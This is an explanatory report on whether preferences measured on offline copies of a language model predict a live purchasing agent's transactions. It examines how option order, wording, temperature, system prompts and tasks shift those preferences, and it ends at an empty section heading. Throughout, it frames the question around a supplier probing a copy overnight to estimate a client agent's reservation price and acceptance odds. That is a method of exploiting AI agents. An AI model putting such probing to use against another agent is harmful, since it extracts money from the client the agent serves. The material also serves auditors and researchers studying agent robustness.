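# Do Preferences Measured on Offline Copies of an AI Agent Predict Its Live Transactions? Prompt and Framing Sensitivity

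## What a preference map is and what transfer would require

Companies and individuals have begun to delegate purchases and negotiations to software agents that run on large language models. Other people can often query the same model in private, as many times as they can afford. They can ask it what it would choose and what it would pay, then assemble the answers into a preference map, which is a table or fitted model of the agent's choices and the prices at which it makes them. Whether this map predicts what the agent does with real money matters to the people whose money it spends and to anyone trying to take that money from them.

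Suppose a client's purchasing agent will ask an office equipment supplier for a quotation tomorrow morning, and the supplier knows which model the agent runs on. Overnight, the supplier asks an offline copy, another instance of that model, several thousand questions about coffee machines, warranties, delivery times and sums of money. In the morning, the supplier has to quote the real agent a price. This is a live transaction because the agent's answer commits the client to something. Transfer is the degree to which the copy's answers predict the agent's answers in the live transaction.

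Bargaining experiments give an idea of what the supplier stands to gain. Each side usually has a reservation price, the highest price a buyer will accept or the lowest a seller will. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), neither side sees the other's reservation price, and accepting a price beyond one's own counts as a loss. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent facing three buyers with hidden budgets and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. On one product, with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, the untrained seller closed early, near cost, with a buyer who did not have the largest budget. After training, the seller noticed that two buyers were stuck at their opening bids, used its remaining messages on the one who kept raising, and sold to that buyer, who had the largest budget.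 A preference map that transferred would give a seller much of this information about buyers before the conversation began.

### From answers to fitted utilities

Researchers build a preference map by inferring a model's preferences from its choices. Several later studies use the procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety. The questioner describes two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and receiving $10, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. Saying that a model "prefers" the kayak means only that it picks the kayak more often, and is not a claim about its desires.

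Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question twenty times, ten with the options in each order. This counterbalancing keeps a habit of answering "A" from being mistaken for a preference. An option's choice probability is the share of runs in which the model picks it.

A list of choice probabilities is already a map, though it covers only the pairs that somebody asked about. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close or that involved outcomes they had rarely sampled, and fitted a statistical model to predict the others. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same method to views about schooling, traces the model to L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. Each outcome gets a bell curve with a mean μ, which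 is its fitted utility, and a spread σ. Thurstone's model treats a choice as a comparison of two random draws, one from each curve, in which the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A has a mean of 1.2, B has a mean of 0.7 and both spreads equal 1, the gap of 0.5 divided by √2 is about 0.35, and Φ(0.35) is about 0.64. The fit predicts that the model picks A in 64 runs out of 100. Fitting means adjusting all the means and spreads (a thousand numbers, for five hundred outcomes) until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

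Adding the same constant to every mean doesn't change the formula's predictions, nor does multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number. A fitted utility of 1.2 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the utility of something else and the size of the spreads. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets the scale in advance by fixing every spread at 1. It also replaces the repeated draws with the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, which takes far fewer queries but requires access to those probabilities.

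### Reading off rates and prices

An exchange rate is the amount of one outcome that the fitted utilities imply the agent would give up for another. To calculate one, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each good. Setting two curves equal gives the quantities at which the model should be indifferent between the goods. The method's best-known results are exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's curves implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such ranking when asked directly.

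A reservation price is the same calculation with money as one of the goods. An example from Mazeika and colleagues shows this without a curve. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car, and the car over $1,000, whichever option was listed first. At $3,000 it answered "A" whether that was the car or the money, which they read as indifference. The car's money value to GPT-4o was therefore between $1,000 and $10,000, and on their reading near $3,000. This still differs from a purchase, because choosing between two gifts does not require the agent to give anything up.

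Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used a method that economists apply to human customers. They gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, club access and other features, then fitted a logit model, which is closely related to Thurstone's. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that feature. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price, both on standardised scales. Converted back into Hong Kong dollars, the ratio gives a value of about HK$849 a night for club access.

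The arithmetic always produces a number, but that number can be meaningless. For several smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Reusens and colleagues found that the fits explained little of the choices and that the price coefficients had the wrong sign, implying a preference for higher prices. They excluded those models from their results. An auditor who receives a map without its measure of fit can't tell whether it should be excluded too.

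### Order, rates and acceptance

A claim that a preference map "transfers" can mean three things. The weakest is that the order of preferences stays the same, so an agent that ranked one machine above another overnight still does so in the morning. A stronger claim is that exchange rates also stay the same. GPT-4o would still rank $10,000 above a car and a car above $1,000 even if the amount it valued equally with a car moved from $1,500 to $9,000, a sixfold change. The strongest claim is that the map predicts the probability that the agent will accept a given offer at a given price.

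Suppose the supplier's overnight fit assigns a mean utility of 1.2 to the coffee machine and 0.5·ln N − 2 to keeping N dollars. The two are equal at about $600, which is the fitted reservation price. The table shows the agent's chance of buying at various prices, once with every spread equal to 1 and once with every spread equal to 0.1.

| Price | Chance of purchase, spreads of 1 | Chance of purchase, spreads of 0.1 |
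|---|---|---|
| $300 | 60% | 99% |
| $500 | 53% | 74% |
| $600 | 50% | 50% |
| $700 | 48% | 30% |
| $900 | 44% | 8% |

Both columns share the same order of preferences and the same reservation price, but they lead to very different pricing decisions. If the machine costs the supplier $400, the most profitable price under the narrow spreads is around $610. Under the wide spreads, the agent would still buy more than one time in five at a price of $5,000, so on paper the supplier should keep raising the price well past $5,000. The second result is not credible, but it shows how much a pricing decision depends on the spread, the part of the fit that a ranking leaves out.

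This is why someone who wants to exploit the agent usually needs acceptance probabilities. The exploiter's expected profit is the margin multiplied by the chance of a sale, and asking for slightly too much loses the deal altogether. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. It is even harder to construct, because the agent has to accept every bet. But a marketplace deciding which rival product to display next to its own may need only the order of the agent's preferences, and so may an auditor checking whether an agent favours its developer's products. A seller who meets thousands of instances of the same agent can also start from a rough map and learn the acceptance curve from live sales.

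### The case for a map that belongs to the model

*Utility Engineering* makes the strongest case that a preference map describes the model itself and so should still apply when the model is used elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 of them open, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They tested each fit on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of those pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Accuracy rose with capability, correlating at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Larger models were also more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and then z over x.

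The map also survived a series of changes in how the questions looked. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers

- translated the questions and outcomes, so that they could compare seven languages in all;
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors;
- rephrased the question itself;
- replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2;
- placed long software-engineering logs, unrelated to the choice, before the question.

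The fitted utilities correlated strongly across the variants of each kind. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, left the correlation of the fitted means above 0.99.

Newer work supports the central finding. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same rise of coherence with capability across more models and new question sets, using models' choices rather than their stated preferences, though it also cites work that found only moderate coherence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 Thurstonian fits, one for each combination of model and subject area, passed a threshold of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. However, the paper's title suggests that a good fit may not carry over into behaviour.

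The results are good evidence that the order of preferences carries over between wordings, but they give the supplier only weak evidence about whether an agent says yes at $700. To compute accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues reduced each choice probability to a verdict for one outcome or the other, so 92% measures how well the fit recovers the direction of a preference, not whether a predicted 64% was really 64%. They also drew the test pairs at random from a list on which many comparisons are lopsided, whereas a price negotiation takes place around the reservation price, where the agent is by definition indifferent. The robustness checks have a similar gap. A correlation between two sets of utilities doesn't change if every utility in one set doubles, but with unchanged spreads the doubling would alter almost every acceptance probability.

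Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the checks changed the form of the question but never the job the model was doing while it answered. When Trhlik and colleagues varied the job, the overall order held, but exchange rates moved by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. The software logs used in the checks were long but had nothing to do with the choice, whereas nearly everything a purchasing agent reads before it buys bears on the choice. Preferences also carried over imperfectly in Mazeika and colleagues' own test of less constrained behaviour. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

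### What can differ between the copy and the live agent

The overnight copy and the morning agent may run on the same model but receive quite different inputs. In the supplier's case, the inputs differ in the following ways.

| What can differ | Overnight, with the copy | In the morning, with the live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | The supplier shows both orders and averages | The agent sees one order |
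| Wording | The supplier's own phrasing | The client's request and the supplier's offer |
| Sampling settings | The supplier chooses them | The client or its software provider chooses them |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) | None, or a guess | The client's rules, perhaps with a budget |
| Task | Answer with one letter | Complete a purchase in several steps |
| Retrieved text | None | Product pages, reviews and company policies that the agent looks up |
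| Conversation history | Empty | Earlier messages and past orders |
| Model version | Whichever version the supplier can reach | Possibly a newer or specially trained one |

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gathers studies in which choices shifted with several of these, and adds two more factors, the persona the model has to adopt and how much it reasons before answering. It also notes that existing studies often elicit preferences without testing whether they explain behaviour in strategically different settings, the test the supplier would need.

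The supplier can address some rows of the table with modest effort. It can ask in both orders, in twenty phrasings and at several temperatures, and measure how much the answers vary. The other rows depend on information the client doesn't share. Model version falls between these groups, because the supplier may know the model's name but still be querying last month's release. Trhlik and colleagues call their measurements a snapshot and expect that sensitivity to context may change as developers retrain their models.

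The system prompt is the hardest of these to work around, because it may contain the very number the supplier wants to estimate. In the bargaining experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), each agent's instructions contain a persona and a reservation price, and state that the agent can always trade with the market at that price if the talks fail. A copy of the model without those instructions has never seen the price, so questioning it overnight can't reveal it. If the client has written "spend no more than $500" and the agent obeys, the supplier's estimate of $600 is wrong, however carefully it was fitted. If the client has said nothing about price, the agent has to rely on the model's own tendencies, and the overnight map is most likely to be right in that case.

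## How option order, wording and temperature change a choice

The supplier can learn the model's own tendencies only by asking it questions, and every question comes with a particular option order, wording and temperature. These don't change what a coffee machine is worth, but they can change which one the model picks. Four papers from July to October 2026 give an idea of how much.

### A formula for a one-word answer

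Suppose a model has to choose between two coffee machines, A and B, and can answer with only one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, with the probability of a token with score s proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. If A and B are the only likely answers, the log odds of choosing A are A's score minus B's score, all divided by T.

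Now split each score into the utility of the machine that the answer stands for and a bonus b for whichever machine comes first. The bonus is the position bias, and it is negative if the model favours second place. Write Δu for the utility of A minus the utility of B. The log-odds of picking A are then

(Δu + b)/T when A comes first

(Δu − b)/T when A comes second

Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so log-odds of zero mean an even chance.

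At a temperature of 1, a model that mildly prefers B (Δu = −0.3) and has a position bias of b = 0.8 would choose A 62% of the time when A comes first (log-odds 0.5) and 25% of the time when A comes second (log-odds −1.1). The table repeats the calculation at lower temperatures, and its last column shows what the model would do without position bias.

| Temperature | Picks A when A comes first | Picks A when A comes second | Average of the two | Picks A with no position bias |
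|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 25% | 44% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 10% | 42% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.4% | 46% | 18% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the average is nearly right. The average becomes less accurate as the temperature falls, and at temperatures near zero it reaches 50%, which looks like perfect indifference. Without the position bias, the model would pick B every time at those temperatures. In general, at very low temperatures the model picks the same machine in both orders if Δu is larger in size than b, and the same position in both orders if b is larger.

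In the car example from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000. By the formula, this shows only that its preference between the car and the money was weaker than its position bias. Its true point of indifference could be some way above or below $3,000.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the softmax rule is identical to the conditional logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972 to describe human choices. That model differs from Thurstone's only in the shape of the random shocks added to each utility, which follow the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution instead of a bell curve. In a language model, the temperature sets the size of the shocks. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone who can run an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers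 are public, can directly read the scores that act as its utilities.

The proof covers only the step from scores to choices. It doesn't show that the scores depend only on the machines, or that each score can be split into a utility and a position bonus. The assumption of two possible answers can also fail. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster suggest that an auditor can check any model by repeating the measurement at a second temperature, where the log-odds should all grow or shrink by the same factor.

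### What averaging over both orders gives

Counterbalancing works better on log-odds than on percentages. The average of (Δu + b)/T and (Δu − b)/T is Δu/T, so the bias b cancels at any temperature. At T = 0.2, the two log-odds in the example are 2.5 and −5.5. Their average is −1.5, or a probability of 18%, which matches the last column of the table. Buchanan and Foster correct for position this way, taking half the difference between the scores in the two layouts.

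The correction needs good estimates of both probabilities, which are hard to get at low temperatures. If the model picks A 0.4% of the time when A comes second, ten runs will contain no A 96% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds minus infinity. An experimenter can instead read the token probabilities directly, where the provider reveals them, or sample at a temperature near 1. Buchanan and Foster could read the probabilities from Google's commercial model, but for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models they had to ask the same question 20 to 50 times.

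Even a perfect correction does not predict a single live transaction, because the agent sees the options in only one order. The agent in the example buys machine A with a probability of 62% or 25%, depending on which machine the quotation puts first. The average, 44%, is a fair forecast for a long run of transactions in which chance decides the order. To forecast a single transaction, the supplier needs Δu, b and the order the agent will see.

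A small position bias can change a reservation price substantially. Suppose the utilities from the supplier's overnight fit, 1.2 for the coffee machine and 0.5·ln N − 2 for keeping N dollars, are also the model's scores, and the agent runs at a temperature near zero with a bias of only 0.2 toward the first option. If buying is listed first, the agent accepts any price up to about $900. If keeping the money is listed first, it stops at about $400. The corrected map puts the reservation price at $600, where the effects of the two orders cancel, but a live agent with this bias never acts on a $600 limit.

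An auditor should therefore counterbalance option order when describing the model, but copy the transaction's layout when predicting a transaction. Copying isn't always possible. An agent may only say yes or no to a price, and a bias measured on two-item lists has no obvious counterpart there. A later section shows that position has its own effects on shopping pages with dozens of products.

### When position decides

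Buchanan and Foster tested the formula's main implication, that position should matter most when the options are close in value. In June 2026 they asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio was described by an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

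The seven open-weight models chose between each pair of portfolios in both layouts. If a model picked the same position both times, position rather than content determined its answer. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility according to the model's own fitted preferences. After correction for position, the average size of the log-odds between the portfolios fell from 6.1 to 4.2 to 1.8 across the three groups.

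In their main text, Buchanan and Foster say that models show the bias only when the two portfolios are identical, so nothing is lost. Their own counts contradict this, because the portfolios in the 14% and 42% groups were not identical. A model loses little, by its own fitted utility, when position settles a choice between two options it values equally. But the client may not value them equally, and one may come from a seller who is charging more.

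A model's position bias, b, also varies with the options it is given. Buchanan and Foster estimated a bias of 0.3 towards the first position for Qwen 3 8B on the set of menus they designed for precision. On ten sets drawn at random from the same range of portfolios, the average was −1.0, a bias towards the second position. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found similar variation across topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, the first of two numbers 63% of the time and the first of two fictional cities 51% of the time. GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39% of the time.

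Averaging the log-odds over both orders still works in these conditions, as long as the bias for a given pair is the same in both layouts. Measuring b once on a convenient set of questions and then applying it to the live transaction does not work.

The number of options also matters. Under the conditional logit model, the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on the list. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. Their index equals 1 when the odds between the original two stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and GPT-4o 0.30. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. A supplier who tests a copy of an agent only on pairs could therefore mispredict how the agent chooses among three quotations, even if the agent would never buy the worst one.

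### When the model reasons before answering

The formula describes the sampling of one token. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the final answer depends on that text, and temperature affects every token of it. The probability of picking A is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might produce, weighted by their probability, and no single utility gap divided by T reproduces this average.

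Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins by discussing price in 40% of runs and then recommends B. In the other 60%, it begins with the warranty (35%) or noise (25%) and recommends A. At a temperature near zero, it always begins with the most likely opening, price, and so always recommends B. Under the formula, this reversal couldn't happen, because changing T scales the log-odds but can't change their sign.

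Buchanan and Foster repeated their measurements on four small open-weight models after telling them to explain their reasoning first, and the position bias grew in all four. Part of the growth occurred because reasoning usually made the scores respond more strongly to everything. Dividing the bias by the weight each model put on expected return adjusts for this. The result is roughly how many extra percentage points of return would raise an option's score as much as listing it first.

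| Model | Answering at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The returns in the experiment ran from 2% to 18%, so a bonus of 14 points covers nearly the whole range. The figures may not carry over to the systems that companies use for purchasing, because the models tested are small and were prompted to explain themselves rather than trained to reason. They do show that we can't assume reasoning removes the problem, and that preferences measured from instant answers may not match those of an agent that deliberates.

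### How much the wording matters

Studies have shown since at least 2021 that language models are sensitive to the form of a question. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2022 in which models favoured the labels of the last worked examples in a prompt, or changed their answers when the examples were reordered. Studies from 2023 and 2024 documented the effects of option order, option labels and prompt formatting. The models tested are no longer in use, but the findings shaped the controls in the 2026 papers.

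The most thorough recent test is by Blumer and colleagues. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They then asked about 200 pairs of items in both orders with every version, for 20,000 comparisons per model and subject. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, chosen partly to keep the cost down.

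All five models tended to pick the larger of two numbers (between 70% and 79% of the time) and names that were popular among babies born in 2020. But the strength of a preference, and sometimes its direction, varied with the version of the question. The models seemed to pick the first option more often when given commands such as "Please indicate…" than when asked ordinary questions. Wordings that led them to pick the first name more often tended to have the same effect with cities, which suggests that part of the position bias comes from the wording.

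One version of the question asked which of the two items the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose whichever came first in alphabetical or numerical order, which is a reasonable reading of the question but not a preference. Blumer and colleagues also measured consistency by the share of comparisons that contradict the best single ranking of the items. For numbers, that share was 0.2% with this wording and a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". An auditor who chose the more consistent wording would therefore have measured how the model sorts numbers instead of which ones it prefers.

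Wording, however, accounted for only 1% to 20% of the variance in the results, depending on the model and the subject. The identity of the pair accounted for 3% to 43%, and most of the rest was sampling noise. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on numbers and on names was too small to distinguish from noise. Temperature mattered even less in this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1. But these figures are averages over 200 pairs and 50 wordings, so a pair that moves from 60% to 95% can offset another that moves from 40% to 5%. A seller's pricing depends on the individual pair.

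Buchanan and Foster tried only three wordings, but they measured how each affected the exchange rate between risk and return. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted preferences implied that a rise in a portfolio's standard deviation from 10% to 20% required about 1.3 extra percentage points of return under two wordings and 1.5 under the third. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 2.7 points under one wording, 1.7 under another and less than 0.1 when the options appeared as a compact table. Llama's scores barely responded to return, and because the exchange rate is calculated by dividing by that response, small changes in wording shifted it a lot. Exchange rates seem to be more sensitive to wording when the underlying preference is weak.

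### Whether a single ranking is enough

All of this assumes that the model has one set of utilities, which order, wording and chance then disturb. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time. If A beats C only 55% of the time, no single ranking can explain all three results, however noisy the choices are.

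Chawla and colleagues collected repeated choices from seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. To estimate how many violations of transitivity to expect by chance, the researchers fitted the best single ranking to each model's choices and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real data contained more violations than the simulated data in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

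They then repeated the test with the wording and the order both fixed, and the excess remained for every model. They take this as evidence that neither wording nor order can be the cause. This does not rule out order, because fixing the order keeps the position bias in the data, and a model with a single ranking and a constant bias can produce a violation. Suppose the options always appear in the order X, Y, Z, and the model ranks Z 1.2 above X and X 0.3 above Y. With a position bias of 0.8 toward the earlier option and a temperature of 1, Z beats X 60% of the time and X beats Y 75% of the time, but Z beats Y only 67% of the time.

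This objection does not apply to the main test, which uses both orders equally often and so cancels the effect of a constant bias. But the test pools four wordings, and models might rank items differently under each. A test with one wording and both orders would separate the two explanations. In either case, the choices do not fit a single ranking plus independent noise, which the usual preference map assumes.

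Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and answers from one of them in each run. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives. The number of rankings varied widely. On the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five. Chawla and colleagues concede that noise correlated across items could produce the same pattern, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist.

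If they are right, a fitted utility averages over rankings, and a single purchase would follow only one of them. The agent might then choose one machine in 12 of 20 purchases without being close to indifferent in any of them.

### Evidence of stability

By contrast, Huang and colleagues concluded that the preferences of nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families were robust to changes in temperature, prompt wording and option order. In their view, the choice of model matters more than the wording.

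The difference in method explains much of the disagreement. The researchers asked the model for a whole probability distribution at once, instead of asking for one choice many times. In the main experiment, the model received a description of a traveller and a list of 300 American airports, and gave the probability that the traveller would choose each one. The researchers repeated each query up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The five most likely destinations settled quickly, while the list of less likely ones kept growing. For Llama 3.3 70B and a traveller leaving from Indianapolis, a single run named 19 destinations and 20 runs together named 32.

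This shows that a model can consistently name the same favourites, which might be useful to a marketplace but is less informative about a seller's problem. The model writes down these probabilities when asked for numbers, and they may not match how often it would pick each option. Being among the top five of 300 is also a coarse test, since an option can stay there while its probability falls by half. In one check on option order, Huang and colleagues shuffled the airports fifteen times, but they tracked how many new destinations turned up over repeated runs, not which ones ranked highest.

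Their comparison between models is more useful to the supplier. They measured the distance between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Different sizes of Llama, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, were 0.36 to 0.50 apart and rarely agreed on the same top five. Changing details of the prompt, such as the traveller's age or the season, moved a model's answers by 0.13 to 0.33. For scale, a model that picks machine A 62% of the time and one that picks it 25% of the time are only about 0.1 apart. The second range does not measure sensitivity to framing, because changing the season or the traveller changes the content of the prompt. But the first range is a reason not to query a cheaper model from the same family as a stand-in for the one that will make the purchase.

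The findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because strong preferences survive changes of order, wording and temperature, while weak ones often do not. A preference map can therefore rank the most and least preferred options reliably and still be wrong near the reservation price. Later evidence also suggests that paraphrasing and temperature change a map less than the model's task does.

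### Separating noise from a real effect

If a model picks machine A in 12 of 20 runs under one wording and in 8 of 20 under another, the difference may be due to chance. The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of the choice and n the number of runs. With p = 0.5 and 20 runs, it is 11 percentage points for each share and 16 for the difference between them, so a 20-point gap is well within the range of chance. Detecting a true difference of five points with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 800 runs under each wording.

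By the same arithmetic, the gap between 62% and 25% in the example at the start of this section is less than two standard errors wide with ten runs in each order. Mazeika and colleagues used ten runs per order, which can be enough when a fit pools thousands of pairs but can't establish the position bias on any particular pair. The remedy is to measure the noise before looking for an effect.

1. Fix the model version, wording, order, temperature and system prompt, and ask the same question many times. The variation between runs is sampling noise.
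2. Change one thing, such as the order, and ask the same question the same number of times. Alternate between the two conditions rather than running one after the other, so that a change on the provider's side affects both.
3. Compare the difference between the conditions with the variation from the first step. An effect is systematic if it is larger than noise would produce and reappears in a fresh set of runs.
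4. Repeat this on many pairs, including pairs close to indifference, and report how the effect varies from pair to pair as well as its average.

Blumer and colleagues followed this logic with their 50 wordings. Each wording produced 400 answers per model and subject, so chance alone should make the results for different wordings differ by a few points. They tested whether the actual spread was wider, and for most models it was. When they tested a preference, such as the one for larger numbers, they counted each pair of items as one independent observation, although each had up to 100 answers behind it. A hundred answers about one pair give a good measure of a model's choice on that pair but reveal very little about its choices on other pairs it might face.

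When the model's scores are visible, the first step takes very little compute. One run of an open-weight model gives the exact probability of each answer, without sampling noise, so any difference between two wordings beyond rounding error is a systematic effect of the wording on that question. The last step is still necessary because the effect may be specific to that question.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

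Commercial services sometimes return different answers to identical requests even when the temperature is set to zero to avoid noise. At that setting the model always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

A language model's scores can differ slightly between identical requests because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The model performs billions of such operations for each token. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, the type of chip and the way the work is divided can all change the order.

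Such differences matter only when two answers have almost the same score, but those are the cases the supplier cares about. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can make two options in that range tie or swap if their scores differ by less than this. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds changes an even chance by 2.5 percentage points, but at a temperature of zero it can turn a certain "yes" into a certain "no". If the model reasons first, one changed word early in the text can change the rest of the argument.

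Providers can also change the model behind a name. Chawla and colleagues used only open-weight models because a commercial service may alter its weights, default settings or behaviour over time. One of the commercial models in Buchanan and Foster's study had an identifier ending in "latest", which does not specify a version, so someone who repeats the study with that identifier may get a different model. Auditors cannot always control the temperature either. Blumer and colleagues could run GPT-5 Mini only at a temperature of 1.

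Ten identical answers at temperature zero provide little more evidence than one, and they don't show whether the gap between the options' scores is 0.01 or 10. An auditor who needs to know how the agent will respond to a slightly higher price has to measure that gap, either from the model's scores or from many runs at a higher temperature.

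## How the system prompt and the task change measured preferences

The live agent will make its choices partway through a job for the client, while following standing instructions that the supplier has never read. Experiments from 2026 measured how much such jobs and instructions change a model's preferences.

### The same questions inside five tasks

In a study published in June 2026, Trhlik and colleagues put identical questions inside different writing tasks to isolate the effect of the task. In four versions, they began the prompt by telling the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. After the two options, they told it to reason within that task and then choose. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The added lines did not describe the options or assign the model a persona. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before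 choosing A or B.

Five models took part: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices, about half between countries and half between outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*.

Trhlik and colleagues used their country questions to revisit an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini make 20.3 million comparisons of places and concluded that favouring the Global North was an intrinsic feature of the technology. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in both option orders 97% of the time, so the measurement was stable by the usual standard. Trhlik and colleagues used 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South, and six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have established indices.

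For each trait and each pair of tasks, the researchers tested whether the task changed the model's choices, counting only choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped. The task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the instructions significantly changed the model's choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). At the researchers' threshold, about one test in twenty would show a change by chance alone, so the temperature result is what chance would produce, and the rewording result is hard to distinguish from chance.

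These percentages count detectable changes and don't measure their size. The average country moved 0.36 places out of 15 when the wording changed and 1.03 places when the task changed. The 1.03 covers only the matters of taste, where changing either the wording or the task had a larger effect. The table shows how many places higher Llama 3.3 70B ranked the average Global North country than the average Global South country on the matters of taste. A gap of 7.5 would put every northern country above every southern one.

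| Task | Gap, original wording | Gap, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Rewording changed the gap by at most a third of a place, while switching from the neutral question to a vlog script reduced it by three quarters.

The task also changed how consistently a model chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same country in both option orders in 92% of trials under the neutral question, but in 72% when it was writing a Reddit post. An auditor who measures position bias or noise in one task therefore can't assume it will be the same in another.

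Asking for a bare answer doesn't avoid the problem. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose without reasoning, the task changed its choices significantly in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22 with reasoning, which Trhlik and colleagues attribute to less noisy answers. But the shift was smaller. Between the neutral question and the vlog script, the gap fell by about one place, from 3.35 to 2.38, compared with two places with reasoning.

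### A stable order and unstable rates

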